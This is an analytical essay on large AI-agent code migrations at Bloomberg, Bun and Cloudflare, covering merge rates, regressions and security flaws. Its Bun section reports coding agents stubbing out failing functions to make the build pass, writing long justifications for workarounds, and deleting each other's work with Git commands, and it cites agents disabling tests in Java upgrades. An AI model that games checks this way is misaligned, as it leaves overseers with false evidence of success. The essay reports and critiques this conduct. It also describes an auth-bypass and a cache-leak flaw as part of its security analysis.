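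Corchero and colleagues consider these records essential, but they didn't compare results with and without them. Their case is still fairly convincing, because you can't tell from source code which version of a library a particular cluster runs.

### What the owners did with the changes

The study counted pull requests opened by 30 April 2026 and recorded their status on 30 June. The bottom row of the table is derived from the other rows.

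| | C++ build migration | Python packaging migration |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests opened | 2,039 | 294 |
| Merged | 698 (34.2%) | 31 (10.5%) |
| Rejected | 165 (8.1%) | 64 (21.8%) |
| No decision | 1,176 (57.7%) | 199 (67.7%) |
| Merged, as a share of those decided | 80.9% | 32.6% |

The most common outcome in both campaigns was no response. Many of the teams that didn't respond may never have formed an opinion of the change, so the bottom row is probably a better measure of what owners thought once they had looked. Owners who responded accepted four in five of the C++ changes and one in three of the Python ones.

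The rejections make the Python campaign look worse than it was. They came from 51 repositories, and the owners of 34 later did the migration themselves. In 14 cases they reused most of the pipeline's changes. Developers often closed a pull request and opened their own because they lacked permission to correct the bot's version. Counting all 34 as successes would raise the Python rate from 10.5% to about 22%, still well below the C++ rate. But these teams had to do work that the pipeline was supposed to save them, and at least some had found faults to correct.

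### Does loop depth explain the gap?

Corchero and colleagues attribute much of the difference to feedback loop depth. The reviewer of a C++ change mostly checks a build file that already works, while the owner of a Python project has to deploy the change to find out whether it works. The Python owner carries the risk, so they have good reason to wait or refuse. This explanation fits the results, but the campaigns differed in several other ways that would also have favoured C++, and Corchero and colleagues acknowledge that two campaigns are too few to separate the causes.

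The migrations' low priority explains the unanswered pull requests better than it explains the difference between the Python and C++ acceptance rates. Neither migration had a deadline or a security reason, and developers had requested neither. *User-Centric Deployment of Automated Program Repair at Bloomberg* (Williams, Mechtaev and colleagues, 2023) reports that developers accepted only 5–8% of the unrequested pull requests from an earlier Bloomberg tool, which removed old feature flags. By that standard, the Python rate of 10.5% is ordinary, but the C++ rate of 34.2% needs explaining.

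Developers at the same company respond very differently to changes they have asked for. *Pomona* (Williams, Evripiotis and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that makes small improvements to code quality. A member of one Bloomberg team started each run by hand, and the team merged 32 of the 39 resulting pull requests. Four of the seven rejections were accidental duplicates. Half of the 39 were closed within about two and a quarter hours. The changes were also small, with a median of 37 lines, so it isn't clear how much of the success came from the team having asked for them.

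The C++ campaign also started earlier, which gave owners more time to respond. This could matter a lot, because C++ merges were still rising at a constant rate two months after the last pull request opened. More time would shrink the share of pull requests still undecided, but it would not obviously change the ratio of merges to rejections unless owners tend to reject quickly and merge slowly.

The effect of the part-time engineer who supported reviews is harder to dismiss. Someone who answers questions and chases replies could lead to more decisions and turn some likely rejections into merges. The study gives no figures showing how much difference this made.

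Owners may also have seen build changes as less risky. *AI builds, We Analyze* (Ghammam and Almukhtar, 2026) examined 387 pull requests in which AI agents had changed build files in open-source projects. Developers merged 61.4% of them, usually without edits and as soon as the automatic checks had passed. The study did not compare build changes with other kinds of change, so this could reflect trust in the checks as much as a relaxed attitude to build files. Any such trust was partly misplaced, because the agents' changes introduced new quality problems into 66 of 945 build files. These included five cases of login credentials written directly into a file, which need not stop a build from passing.

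The strongest rival explanation is that the C++ projects were more alike. They fell into a few similar archetypes, so a fix for one project improved many others. The Python projects fell into 18 archetypes, with many one-off cases. The similarity of the C++ projects could have led to better changes even if the checks had been equally strong in both campaigns. It would also have helped reviewers, who can learn what to expect when edits are alike.

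*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) offers some support for this. It examined 9,428 closed pull requests by AI agents in popular open-source Python projects and found that narrow, well-defined tasks generally had higher and steadier merge rates than tasks that required a broad understanding of the program. Developers merged 77% of the pull requests, close to the C++ figure for decided changes and far above the Python packaging figure. But most of these projects had chosen to use agents, so their reviewers were probably more receptive than Bloomberg's.

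A migration at Spotify partly separates uniformity from loop depth. A later part of Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* series describes an attempt to move about 1,800 data pipelines (programs that process data in stages) off two outdated datasets. Pipelines in two of the company's frameworks followed a fairly standard form but rarely had unit tests that ran during the build. Those in a third framework, Scio, had such tests but varied greatly from team to team. Spotify gave up on the Scio pipelines because it could not write a manageable prompt that covered all the variation. In the standardised frameworks, it rolled out 240 pull requests, which the owning teams tested by hand.

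In that case, uniformity determined whether the agent could do the job, while the lack of tests gave the owners more work but didn't stop the migration. The owners at Spotify had more reason to do that work than those at Bloomberg, because Spotify wanted to retire the old datasets within six months. Spotify doesn't say how many pull requests it opened, so there is no merge rate to compare.

Loop depth probably contributed to the gap at Bloomberg, but it's impossible to tell from the evidence how much. The team already intends to run Python projects' own tests before opening pull requests, so it could measure the effect by doing this for a randomly chosen half of the remaining repositories and comparing the owners' decisions in the two halves. The type of migration, the priority and the amount of support would be the same in both halves.

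Even then, the merge rate, like Amazon's 79%, would measure only how many changes people accepted. Corchero and colleagues don't report how many merged changes later caused faults. If a build file loses the rounding option and its C++ owner merges it because the build passed, the merge still counts as a success. Spotify considers changes that pass the automatic checks but behave incorrectly to be its most serious kind of failure, partly because reviewers find them hard to spot among thousands of others.

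### The cost of accepting a change

Bloomberg's experts estimate that migrating a project by hand takes about two days in C++ and one to two days in Python. At that rate, the 698 merged C++ changes replaced about 1,400 days of work, before subtracting the time spent building the pipeline and reviewing its output. The cost of running the model was negligible by comparison. The time estimates come from the team that built the system, and nobody timed any manual migrations.

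Automating a change mainly saves work for whoever would have written it. The team that owns the code still has to read, test and deploy the change and deal with any failure, while the benefit is spread across the company and may take years to appear. A team that ignores such a pull request may be making a reasonable choice, even if the code is correct.

Different parts of the owners' work need different remedies. Running more tests in the pipeline reduces the owners' testing and the chance of a failure after deployment, but someone still has to read the change. Smaller changes are easier to read. The team that adopted Pomona limited itself to about one pull request a day, and later set a limit of 100 lines that the tool enforces. Neither more tests nor smaller changes remove the work of deployment, the step that mattered most for the Python changes.

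Corchero and colleagues therefore want to let teams request deep-loop migrations when they are ready to test and deploy them. They also plan to let owners correct the generated pull request directly. For archetypes with about 20 repositories or fewer, they found that automating each further special case takes more work than it saves, and they recommend giving owners an unfinished change to complete by hand.

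## Bun's port from Zig to Rust

Bun is a widely used program that runs JavaScript and TypeScript outside a web browser, and it also installs packages, bundles files and runs tests. Its developers had written most of it in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand. Coding agents ported that code to Rust, whose compiler rejects many memory errors before the program can run. When Bun made the move in May 2026, one engineer accepted about a million new lines at once, whereas at Bloomberg each pull request went to a team that owned the code and could refuse the change.

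*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) is the fullest account of the port. Jarred Sumner created Bun and now works for Anthropic, which has owned Bun since December 2025 and builds its coding agent, Claude Code, on it. Anthropic's own model, a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, did much of the work, so the company has every reason to want the port to look good. But Bun's code is public, so outsiders could check parts of the account, and some started within two days of the merge.

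The Zig version had a steady stream of memory errors, such as use-after-free, in which a program frees a piece of memory and then goes on using it, although it may by then hold something else. JavaScript frees memory automatically and Zig doesn't, so Bun's developers had to keep track of both systems. Rust frees a value automatically when the code that owns it finishes, and its compiler rejects ordinary code that would use the value afterwards.

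Sumner thought a rewrite by hand would take a small team a year, so he set aside a week to see whether the model could do it. According to Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust*, he was still suggesting on 5 May that the new code might never become part of Bun. He merged it on 14 May, 11 days after the work began.

### From a porting guide to a passing test suite

The Zig code had 535,496 lines, excluding comments. Sumner decided to port it all at once and make the Rust look like a line-by-line translation, leaving improvements for later. A reviewer could then compare each new function with the old one, but a faithful translation also copies old bugs.

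He first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote the decisions up as a porting guide. Memory was harder because Rust's compiler must determine which part of a program owns each piece of memory and how long it stays valid, and the Zig code mostly didn't record this. Agents traced how the program used each field of every data structure and proposed a lifetime for it. Two other agents tried to find fault with each proposal before it went into a table of lifetimes.

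*How Bun PR #30412 (claude/phase-a-port) ports Zig to Rust* (michaellady, 2026), an outside analysis compiled with the help of AI agents and since corrected, reports that the table had 2,253 rows. An agent translating a file looked up the lifetimes it needed in the table instead of working them out again. This matters when many agents work in parallel, because when two files share a piece of memory, their translations must be consistent about which one frees it.

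Sumner tried the procedure on three files before starting on all 1,448. At the peak, 64 instances of Claude ran at once and wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, though none of that code worked yet.

The next step was to make the code compile. Bun had been a single compilation unit in Zig, but Sumner wanted to split it into about 100 Rust packages so that it would compile faster. Rust packages can't depend on each other in a circle, so agents first removed the circular dependencies. The compiler then reported about 16,000 errors. Fixing them suited agents well because each error names a file and a line, many agents can share the work, and anyone can see how many errors are left.

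The first version that compiled crashed on startup. Agents repaired one command after another until Bun could run tests, then worked through the test files in batches of about 100. In the first run on the project's build servers, 972 test files failed, and two days later the number was down to 23. On 14 May every test passed on all six platforms (Linux, macOS and Windows, each on two kinds of processor).

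Bun's developers had written its tests in TypeScript, and the tests run Bun from the outside, so the same suite could check both the Zig and Rust versions. On Debian Linux, the suite contains 60,624 tests, which make about 1.39 million checks. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, says this suite made it possible to automate so much of the port. In the benchmark by Li and colleagues, ports of programs over 50,000 lines failed most of their tests. Bun's port was ten times that size and passed all of its tests, which is a large advance. But the conditions were also easier, because Bun's agents used a newer model and could see the tests, and an engineer kept correcting how they worked.

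Sumner says using the model for the port cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to do the same work.

### One implementer, two reviewers and a fixer

Every stage of the port used much the same loop. One instance of Claude, the implementer, wrote a change. At least two others reviewed it, each in a separate context, without seeing the implementer's reasoning. Their instructions were to assume that the code was wrong and find out why. During translation, they also compared the new file with the Zig original, the porting guide and the table of lifetimes. Another instance, the fixer, then applied their findings.

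Sumner separated the roles because people who write code want it merged, which makes them poor judges of it, and he thinks the same is true of Claude. A reviewer with a fresh context also never reads the implementer's reasoning, so it can't adopt mistakes from it. However, all the instances ran on similar models from one company, so they could all miss the same errors, however many fresh contexts were used.

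One bug that the reviewers caught was in code that starts another program and collects its output through a pipe. On Windows, Bun leaves the handling of pipes to libuv, a library written in C. The translated code asked libuv to close a pipe and then finished, with these results:

1. Bun gave libuv the address of the memory that described the pipe.
2. libuv noted the address and returned at once, planning to close the pipe a moment later.
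3. The block of Rust code ended. The variable `pipe` was a `Box`, Rust's type for a piece of memory with a single owner, so Rust freed the memory.
4. libuv came back to finish the job and used memory that Rust had already freed.
5. libuv then called Bun's function `on_pipe_close`, which freed the same memory a second time.

The line that closes the pipe looks correct, and an equivalent line in Zig would have been correct, because Zig doesn't free anything when a block ends. The compiler accepted the Rust version because it can't check what a C library does with an address. A test could easily have missed the fault too, since freed memory often keeps its old contents for a while and the program may still work. The fixer changed `pipe.close(…)` to `Box::leak(pipe).close(…)`. `Box::leak` stops Rust from freeing the memory automatically and leaves that to `on_pipe_close`, so it doesn't cause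 a leak here despite its name.

To find this fault, a reviewer had to combine a rule of Rust with a fact about libuv, and few people could do that reliably while reading thousands of translated files. Sumner shows three such faults that the reviewers caught and says there were many more. He doesn't say how many reported faults were false alarms, so readers can't tell how accurate the reviewers were.

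### What the engineer did himself

For most of the 11 days, Sumner watched the agents' output for signs of trouble. When he found a problem, he generally had Claude change the instructions that had produced it instead of fixing the code directly. The false starts show how he approved the process rather than each change.

About two minutes into the full translation, agents sharing one copy of the code began to set aside or discard each other's unfinished work by running commands in Git, the program that records changes to the code. Sumner had the instructions rewritten to forbid those commands, then split the work across four copies of the code with 16 agents on each.

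A more worrying problem appeared when Sumner asked the agents to get every package to compile. Some replaced functions that contained errors with stubs, which satisfy the compiler without doing the work. May and colleagues found the same kind of shortcut in Java upgrades, where tests were disabled. The agents also began writing long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and he says both problems stopped within a few hours.

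That rule is clever because a person skimming the output can notice suspiciously long comments, whereas nobody can check at a glance whether a million lines are correct. But asking the agents to be careful was not enough for some of Bun's stress tests, which start about 10,000 processes or write gigabytes to disk. The operating system had to limit memory and processor time, and the machine still crashed several times.

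Sumner also read the porting guide and the table of lifetimes. He checked that the reviewing agents were catching real differences between the Zig and the Rust, and he read what he calls "a lot of the code" beside the original, though he doesn't say how much. The merged change added 1,009,272 lines. To read all of it in 11 days, he would have had to read more than 150 lines a minute for ten hours a day. He must have read a sample and relied on the agents for the rest.

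Before merging, he confirmed that the build servers had run the tests rather than skipped them, and he tried several commands on his own machine. He himself decided to merge. At that point he was confident enough to commit to the Rust version but not to release it.

No other person approved the pull request, according to michaellady, so whether the port had any human review depends on who counts as its author. The pull request names Sumner as the author, which would mean that nobody reviewed the port. But if Claude was the author, Sumner was a reviewer who had read part of the change and could have rejected all of it.

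A commenter in Tildes' *rewriting bun in rust* objected that the merge had made people's experience with the code useless overnight, along with every pull request that others had open. Sumner answers such concerns by saying that anyone who understood the Zig code can follow the Rust, because the two look so alike. That is probably true of the program's structure, but the resemblance also hid many of the port's mistakes.

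### What passed every test and still broke

By 8 July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions that the port had introduced, all of which the team had fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. The clearest example is a line in Bun's development server, here in simplified form:

```
Zig:   assert(insertStale(file) == expected)
Rust:  debug_assert!(insert_stale(file) == expected)
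```

The function `insertStale` adds a file to the records that the server uses to refresh a web page when its code changes. It returns the file's position, and the line checks that it is the expected one. In Zig, `assert` is an ordinary function, so the program has to call `insertStale` before it can check the position, and the file gets added in every build.

The Rust compiler keeps `debug_assert!` lines in debug builds, which developers use while working on a program, but removes them from release builds, which go to users, to save time. The call to `insert_stale` is inside one of these lines, so the compiler removes it too. As a result, some pages built with the React library failed with an error after a refresh in release builds, although they worked in debug builds.

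The compiler accepted the line because it is valid Rust. A reviewer comparing the two versions would have seen almost the same words in the same order. A test could have caught the fault only by running a release build of the server, with React, through the kind of refresh that needed the missing file. The safe translation calls the function and stores the result on one line, then checks the result on the next. Once somebody has understood one such fault, a rule-based checker can list every `debug_assert!` that contains a function call, so a team can permanently remove this mistake from the process.

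Three more of the regressions were of quite different kinds:

| Part of Bun | Zig version | Rust version | What users saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading text stored in two-byte units | Ignored a leftover single byte | Stopped the program | A crash on some files with an odd number of bytes |
| Printing coloured text | Replaced colour markers before inserting names | Replaced them afterwards | The name `oxfmt` printed as `oxfmtr` |
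| Storing long file names | Room for 8.4 million | Room for 270,272 | A crash in very large projects |

The last row involved a temporary value that was never replaced, rather than a misleading resemblance. An agent needed a size for a block of memory and put in 64, with a comment saying that a later phase would supply the real number. The original value was 2,048. michaellady found that the merged code contained none of the formal markers that agents used for unfinished work, but this agent had written an ordinary comment, which a search for those markers would not find. Sumner's rule against long excuses had no effect either, because the comment was short. The new limit also exposed an old off-by-one error that the agents had copied from the Zig code.

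The count of 19 regressions is a minimum. In July the stable version of Bun was still the Zig one, so the Rust version had reached only people who chose to try it early and users of products built on it. Sumner compares the regressions with 128 bugs in the last Zig release that the Rust version fixes. In one of his tests, a single process bundled the same project 2,000 times and ended up using 6,745 MB of memory with the Zig version and 609 MB with the Rust version. Users may well be better off overall, though the 128 fixes include work that the team did after the port.

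One group of faults was found before the merge, but not by the tests. A Rust function can take an exclusive reference to an object, which guarantees that nothing else will change the object while the function is using that reference. The compiler relies on this to read a value once and reuse it. But Bun's functions often call JavaScript code, which can call back into Bun and change the same object, leaving the first function with an outdated value. Zig has no such guarantee, so a literal translation can introduce the fault without changing the logic.

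According to michaellady, an audit during the port found 277 suspicious places of this kind, of which 73 remained after adversarial review and 23 were confirmed by reading the compiled machine code. The team changed how Bun generates many of these functions, so that they no longer make the promise by default. By michaellady's reading, all but one of the 23 confirmed faults had been fixed two days after the merge. Few human teams would have read the machine code, so the audit counts in the agents' favour. It also means that a suite with over a million checks could pass while the program contained known errors.

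The same analysis criticises the team for deleting this audit from the repository just before the merge, together with another that listed 26 differences in behaviour between the two versions. Other developers could have used the audits to decide where to look first.

### Changes to the tests

Techzine reported in May that critics accused the team of altering some tests so that the Rust version would pass. Sumner says nobody skipped or deleted any tests, but that doesn't rule out edits. michaellady found several changes to tests in the 48 hours before the merge and suspects the team was adjusting the tests to fit the new program.

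One of these changes was to a test that gave Bun a configuration file with 25,000 tables nested inside each other and expected an error. The Zig version failed on the file because it ran out of stack, the memory that a program uses to track unfinished function calls. The Rust version uses less stack and read the file, so the test failed. Raising the depth in the test was reasonable, since no user wants Bun to fail on a file that it can read. Another late change is titled "revert non-additive test changes", which suggests that the team was undoing edits to existing tests.

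The accusation therefore looks weaker than it first sounds, at least for the changes that michaellady names. A person could settle it with little reading, because the edits to existing tests must be a tiny part of the million lines. An independent reviewer could have approved each of those edits before the merge.

A stronger complaint in the same analysis is that the team never ran the Zig and Rust versions side by side on inputs outside the test suite, although the old program still worked. Feeding both versions a large collection of text files would probably have exposed the crash on input with an odd number of bytes. This comparison would have helped less with the development server fault, which depended on a sequence of events.

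### Undefined behaviour in safe Rust

Rust's compiler enforces rules that keep memory safe, but inside a block marked `unsafe`, the programmer is responsible for some of them. Programs need these blocks for tasks such as calling C libraries. If the unsafe code is correct, the rest of the program, called safe Rust, cannot cause undefined behaviour. After an error of this kind, the language no longer guarantees anything about what the program does, so it may crash, corrupt data or appear to work.

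By 16 May, two days after the merge, developers on the forum Hacker News were discussing a GitHub issue with the title "codebase fails basic miri checks, allows for UB in safe rust". UB stands for undefined behaviour, and Miri is a tool that runs Rust code and reports such errors. Random Chaos' *Bun's Rust rewrite ships undefined behavior, fails basic Miri checks* describes the example in the issue. It involves `PathString`, a type that Bun uses for file paths:

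1. The program creates a `PathString` from a piece of memory containing some text. The `PathString` keeps the address of the text, not a copy.
2. The program frees the memory.
3. The program asks the `PathString` for its text and receives a reference to memory that is no longer valid.

Rust was designed largely to prevent this. Normally the compiler would connect the reference to the original memory and reject the third step. Bun's code broke that connection inside an `unsafe` block, so a developer who wrote only safe code could cause a use-after-free without warning. A Hacker News commenter pointed out that the bug was in Bun's `PathString`, not in Rust.

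The issue doesn't show that Bun ever made this mistake in practice. *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) reports that, according to developers' comments, the problem appears only under specific patterns of use. It also describes the proposed fix, which marks the function that creates a `PathString` as unsafe. That label is accurate because anyone who calls the function is responsible for keeping the memory alive, but the compiler can't check that they do.

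A week after the merge, Bun's AI-generated *Rust codebase audit* (2026) counted 13,365 `unsafe` blocks. It estimated that about 9,300 could become safe code and about 4,000 would have to stay. Its first recommendation was to repair functions that were declared safe but were "wrong today", so `PathString` was not the only such case. Seven weeks later, Sumner still counted about 13,000 uses of `unsafe`, so the team had removed very few.

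Sumner says that about 4% of the Rust code is inside `unsafe` blocks and that 78% of these blocks are a single line. One bad block can still undermine safe code anywhere else in the program, as `PathString` did. But in the Zig version, any line could contain a memory error, and nothing marked the dangerous ones. A reviewer of the Rust version can at least search for `unsafe` and start there, which makes it much easier to focus limited human attention where it is needed. Piirainen therefore goes too far in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* by taking the number of blocks as a sign that the port failed to deliver the memory safety that justified it.

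Bun's build servers now run Miri on a growing part of the code. Rust's documentation for the tool warns that it can only report undefined behaviour in the runs it observes, so a clean result doesn't prove that the code is sound.

### Kelley's objection to the test suite

Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, responded the day after Sumner's account appeared. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (Kelley, 2026), he asks why anyone should trust the test suite to catch the faults in a million lines of unreviewed Rust when it had missed so many bugs in the Zig code. Kelley was on bad terms with Sumner and had a stake in the matter, because Bun was the best-known program written in Zig and had once donated $60,000 a year to the language's foundation.

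The objection is hard to answer for memory errors, because the test suite had missed use-after-free faults for years. Passing it again is weak evidence that the Rust version has no new ones. The objection is weaker for ordinary behaviour, because a port only has to do what the old program did, and a suite can be good at detecting changes even if it missed faults in the old program. Sumner also didn't rely on the tests alone, since Rust's compiler rules out many memory errors in safe code and the reviewing agents found others.

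AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026) defends the port by arguing that Sumner followed a serious procedure, with a trial run, adversarial reviewers and corrections to the process, rather than relying on a single prompt. That description is fair, but it doesn't fully answer Kelley's point, because the procedure didn't include a person examining the dangerous parts of the code line by line.

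Kelley also argues that careful engineering would have removed the bugs without a new language. Sumner answers that the team had already been checking for memory errors on every commit and running a fuzzer around the clock. Kelley says Bun's developers had told him they did no fuzzing. A commenter on Hacker News suggested that both could be right if the fuzzing had begun only recently, but the dispute remains open.

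He is more convincing on the size of the program, which shrank by about 20% on Linux and Windows. By Sumner's own account, the initial changes in the port saved 6.8 MB on Linux, and the rest of the reduction involved other work. OpenNET's *Представлены Buz и Cruller, форки JavaScript-платформы Bun, продолжающие развитие на языке Zig* describes two independent versions of Bun that other developers are continuing in Zig. One, Cruller, is 18% smaller than the last Zig release, though it leaves out the package manager and several other parts.

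Despite all this, Kelley admits that he had not expected the technology to manage such a port, and that it did.

### Security reviews and fuzzing after the merge

Within about two days of the merge, another pull request listed 36 security flaws that an attacker might be able to reach, including some in the package manager and the code for web connections. The count comes from michaellady, who doesn't establish how many of the flaws the port introduced. Some were probably in the Zig version too, since the port was a faithful translation.

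The fixes also needed checking, and the team dropped three that a tool had applied automatically. One created a new use-after-free, another stored short-lived data in a place meant for permanent data, and the third didn't close the hole it was meant to close. michaellady concludes that a team can trust agents to find security flaws but should have a person or an independent tool check the repairs. Three bad fixes are weak evidence for a general rule, but they show that an agent can introduce a new memory error while repairing another.

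By July, Claude Code Security, another Anthropic product, had reviewed the code in 11 rounds, and the team had dealt with the findings. Anthropic's models had written the code, reviewed it and looked for security holes in it. Sumner mentions no security review by an outside firm.

Fuzzing provides evidence that doesn't depend on a model's judgment. The team set up fuzzers for all of Bun's parsers, which read JavaScript, configuration files and other input that may come from strangers. The fuzzers run continuously and favour inputs that reach code not yet exercised. By July they had run the parsers 100 billion times, which had led to about 15 pull requests. Claude writes a test and a fix for each fault, and people review them. This is a sensible use of reviewers, because each pull request is small and comes with an input that triggers the fault. However, fuzzers mostly detect crashes and would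 not have caught `oxfmtr`.

### Version 1.4 and after

Claude Code began using the Rust version of Bun on 17 June, two months before that version's stable release. In effect, Anthropic staged the release, starting with its own customers. Sumner reports that Claude Code started 10% faster on Linux and that hardly anyone noticed any other change.

The widely reported 11 days covered only the time the port took to pass the existing tests. The stable release took much longer. Piirainen, a developer who had used Bun for all his work, lists several announced dates, starting with 7 July, that the team missed. Version 1.4 shipped on 20 August, 98 days after the merge. *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026), the release announcement, says that the version fixes more than 2,900 issues and passes 1,517 more of the tests from Node.js, the older program that Bun aims to replace. New features account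 for some of the delay, so not all 98 days were spent checking the port.

People now write only a small part of Bun's code. In the month before the release, the project's bot made 15,800 commits (recorded changes) and Sumner made 790, by Piirainen's count, and more than 5,000 pull requests were waiting for a decision. Sumner has said that most of Bun's pull requests now come from "Claude prompting Claude". The bot made more than 500 commits a day, too many for a small team to read carefully.

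*Bun v1.4.1* (Jarred, 2026) reports fixes for 202 issues in the version released on 4 September. Version 1.4.3 followed on 10 October with fixes for 166 more. Neither total distinguishes faults introduced by the port from older bugs and feature requests, so there is no reliable update to July's count of 19.

Bun also published security advisories in October. Allam (2026), in *The Bun runtime, now even bunnier*, writes that version 1.4.4 includes the fixes. His company, Trigger.dev, now lets customers run their tasks on that version. He mentions an updated decoder for brotli, a compression format, and the removal of a compromised issuer of security certificates from Bun's trusted list. Neither sounds like a translation error, but he doesn't describe the other fixes.

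The team has since ported another large program, this time going beyond the existing tests. Version 1.4.3 includes a tool, ported from Microsoft's checker, that checks TypeScript code for type errors. It passes all 51,210 official conformance tests, but Sumner (2026) writes in *Bun v1.4.3* that such tests "aren't enough" for a program this complex. The developers therefore also ran both checkers on 72 popular open-source projects, which they had deliberately misconfigured to produce large numbers of errors. Each error had to match in its file, line, column and error code.

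## Cloudflare's reimplementation of Next.js

In February 2026, an engineer at Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, used an AI model to build vinext, a replacement for Next.js that aims to behave like the original but has mostly new code. Bun's agents, by contrast, translated existing source code line by line, which tends to preserve a strange-looking safeguard even if nobody remembers its purpose. A reimplementation includes the safeguard only if its developers learn about it from the documentation, the tests or the old source code.

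Next.js is a framework, a ready-made structure for building websites with React. Vercel develops it and makes money by hosting sites. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, close to half of React developers use Next.js, and Vercel is the best place to run it, partly because the framework's build output is proprietary. Cloudflare wants to host those sites on Workers, its own hosting service. It had relied on OpenNext, a tool that adapts Next.js output for other hosts, but that output changed unpredictably between versions. Cloudflare's reimplementation, vinext, instead provides the functions that Next.js sites use and is built on Vite, a widely used open-source build tool. In principle, a developer can switch to vinext without changing the rest of the site.

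### One engineer, one model and a week

Faulkner, in *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week*, describes how he did it. He is an engineering manager at Cloudflare, and he began by spending a couple of hours planning the design with Claude. He made the first commit on 13 February, then repeated the same steps for each piece of work:

1. He defined a task, such as reproducing one Next.js module.
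2. The model wrote the code and its tests.
3. The test suite ran.
4. If the tests passed, the change went in. If not, the model received the error messages and tried again.

The work took more than 800 sessions and cost about $1,100 in model use. By the end of the week, Faulkner estimated that vinext covered 94% of the functions in Next.js 16.

The suite had more than 1,700 unit tests and 380 browser tests, which operate a running site as a visitor would. Some tests came directly from Next.js and some from OpenNext, but Faulkner doesn't say how many. The model wrote others, which makes them weaker evidence.

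AI agents also reviewed the pull requests, and other agents addressed the review comments. Faulkner made the design decisions and regularly corrected the model, which sometimes wrote code that looked right but didn't match what Next.js does. But his process didn't require anyone to read a change before it was merged, and Techzine's *Cloudflare builds AI-driven alternative to Next.js* reported that no person had yet reviewed the code. Faulkner writes that every line passes "the same quality gates you'd expect from human-written code". The automatic checks fit that description, but many teams would also expect a second person to read code that handles logins.

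He did warn readers that vinext was experimental and hadn't faced meaningful traffic at scale. In early March, the project's README still called it "experimental software with known bugs" and recommended OpenNext to anyone who needed something ready for production. Yet Faulkner's announcement also called vinext a drop-in replacement. It said customers were already running vinext in production, including on a US government site, CIO.gov, so a security flaw could already do real harm.

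### What outsiders found within days

Vercel examined the code first. Its chief executive, posting as @rauchg, said the company had found seven vulnerabilities and reported them privately, and he offered Cloudflare help. Vercel competes with Cloudflare and has an interest in making vinext look unsafe, and his post gives only the number and severity of the flaws.

Hacktron's *vinext* (2026) followed on 27 February with much more detail. A researcher at Hacktron, which sells AI security scanning, gave the company's scanner a description of where attacks might come from and left it running overnight. It returned 45 findings, and he confirmed 24 by hand after discarding false alarms and most of the minor issues.

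| Severity | Vercel | Hacktron |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 2 | 4 |
| High | 2 | 7 |
| Medium | 2 | 8 |
| Low | 1 | 3 |
| Informational | – | 2 |
| Total | 7 | 24 |

The two totals can't be added together because Hacktron says Vercel had reported some of the same flaws. Each company also assigned its own severities, and Hacktron warns that its model often gets them wrong. Many of the 24 findings share a cause. Judging by their titles, all four critical ones concern data leaking between requests, and five of the seven high-severity ones concern how the server interprets addresses. vinext may therefore have had only a handful of serious design errors, though some were very serious. Hacktron published the faulty code for several flaws, along with requests that reproduced them, so readers could check those themselves.

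On 2 March, Sanglé-Ferrière (2026) reported in *How we found and fixed a critical auth bypass* that his company, cubic, which sells code scanning, had run thousands of agents on vinext for 24 hours. He says the agents found hundreds of bugs and security issues, but he describes only one in detail, a flaw that could disable a site's login check.

### An address that two layers read differently

Many Next.js sites check logins in middleware, code that runs before the server chooses which page to send. For example, the middleware might require a login for any address beginning with `/admin`. A visitor can write a character in an address as a percent sign followed by a code, so `%61` means the letter a. The percent sign has its own code, so a visitor can encode a letter twice, and the server must then decode it twice to recover the letter.

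vinext decoded addresses twice, and its middleware ran in between. If someone without a login asked for `/admin` with the first letter encoded twice, the request went through these stages:

| Stage | Address at this stage | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Entry code decodes the address once | `/%61dmin` | The request continues |
| Middleware looks for `/admin` | `/%61dmin` | No match, so no login check |
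| Later code decodes the address again | `/admin` | The server sends the protected page |

Security researchers call this a parser differential, meaning that two parts of a program interpret the same text differently. It is hard to spot in review because decoding an address and comparing it with a protected prefix are both normal operations. A reviewer sees the fault only by following a request through several files. Hacktron says Next.js decodes each address once and passes the result through every stage, whereas vinext had five separate entry points that did not all decode at the same stage.

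An ordinary test of this middleware asks for `/admin` without a login and expects the server to redirect the visitor to the login page. vinext did that correctly. Thousands more ordinary addresses would have made no difference, because for any address *a* without extra encoding,

decode(decode(*a*)) = decode(*a*)

and the middleware and the router see the same text. They disagree only if something is left to decode after the first pass, and a visitor has no honest reason to send such an address to an admin page.

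For every address, the login check must examine the same text that the router uses. A developer can guarantee this by decoding the address once and using the result for both. Sending oddly encoded addresses to both Next.js and vinext and comparing the responses would probably have exposed this flaw, since Next.js was still available and, according to Hacktron, didn't have it.

### A cache that ignores who is asking

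A cache stores a response so that the server can use it again. It files each response under a key and returns the stored copy when a later request has the same key. When a site fetched data from another service, vinext calculated the key like this:

key = f(address, request method, request body)

Private data also depends on who is asking. A request usually carries that information in its headers, either as a login token or as a cookie, and vinext left all headers out of the key. In Hacktron's example, a site fetches each user's profile from an internal service and its developer has turned on caching:

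1. Alice asks for her profile. The cache has no copy, so the server fetches the profile with her token and stores it.
2. Bob asks for his profile. His token is different, but the address, method and body are the same, so the key is too.
3. The server finds the stored copy and sends Bob Alice's profile.

A visitor who wasn't logged in would receive it too. The same code was safe on Next.js, though the developer arguably made a mistake by caching private data. According to Hacktron, Next.js doesn't store a response in the shared cache if the request contains a login token or cookie. Hacktron says this rule came from production incidents, which it doesn't identify, and appears in neither the documentation nor the tests. Someone who reimplemented the cache from the documentation would have had no reason to include the rule.

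A test with one user can't reveal the fault, because Alice receives her own profile each time. The test needs a second user who requests the same address while the copy is still in the cache.

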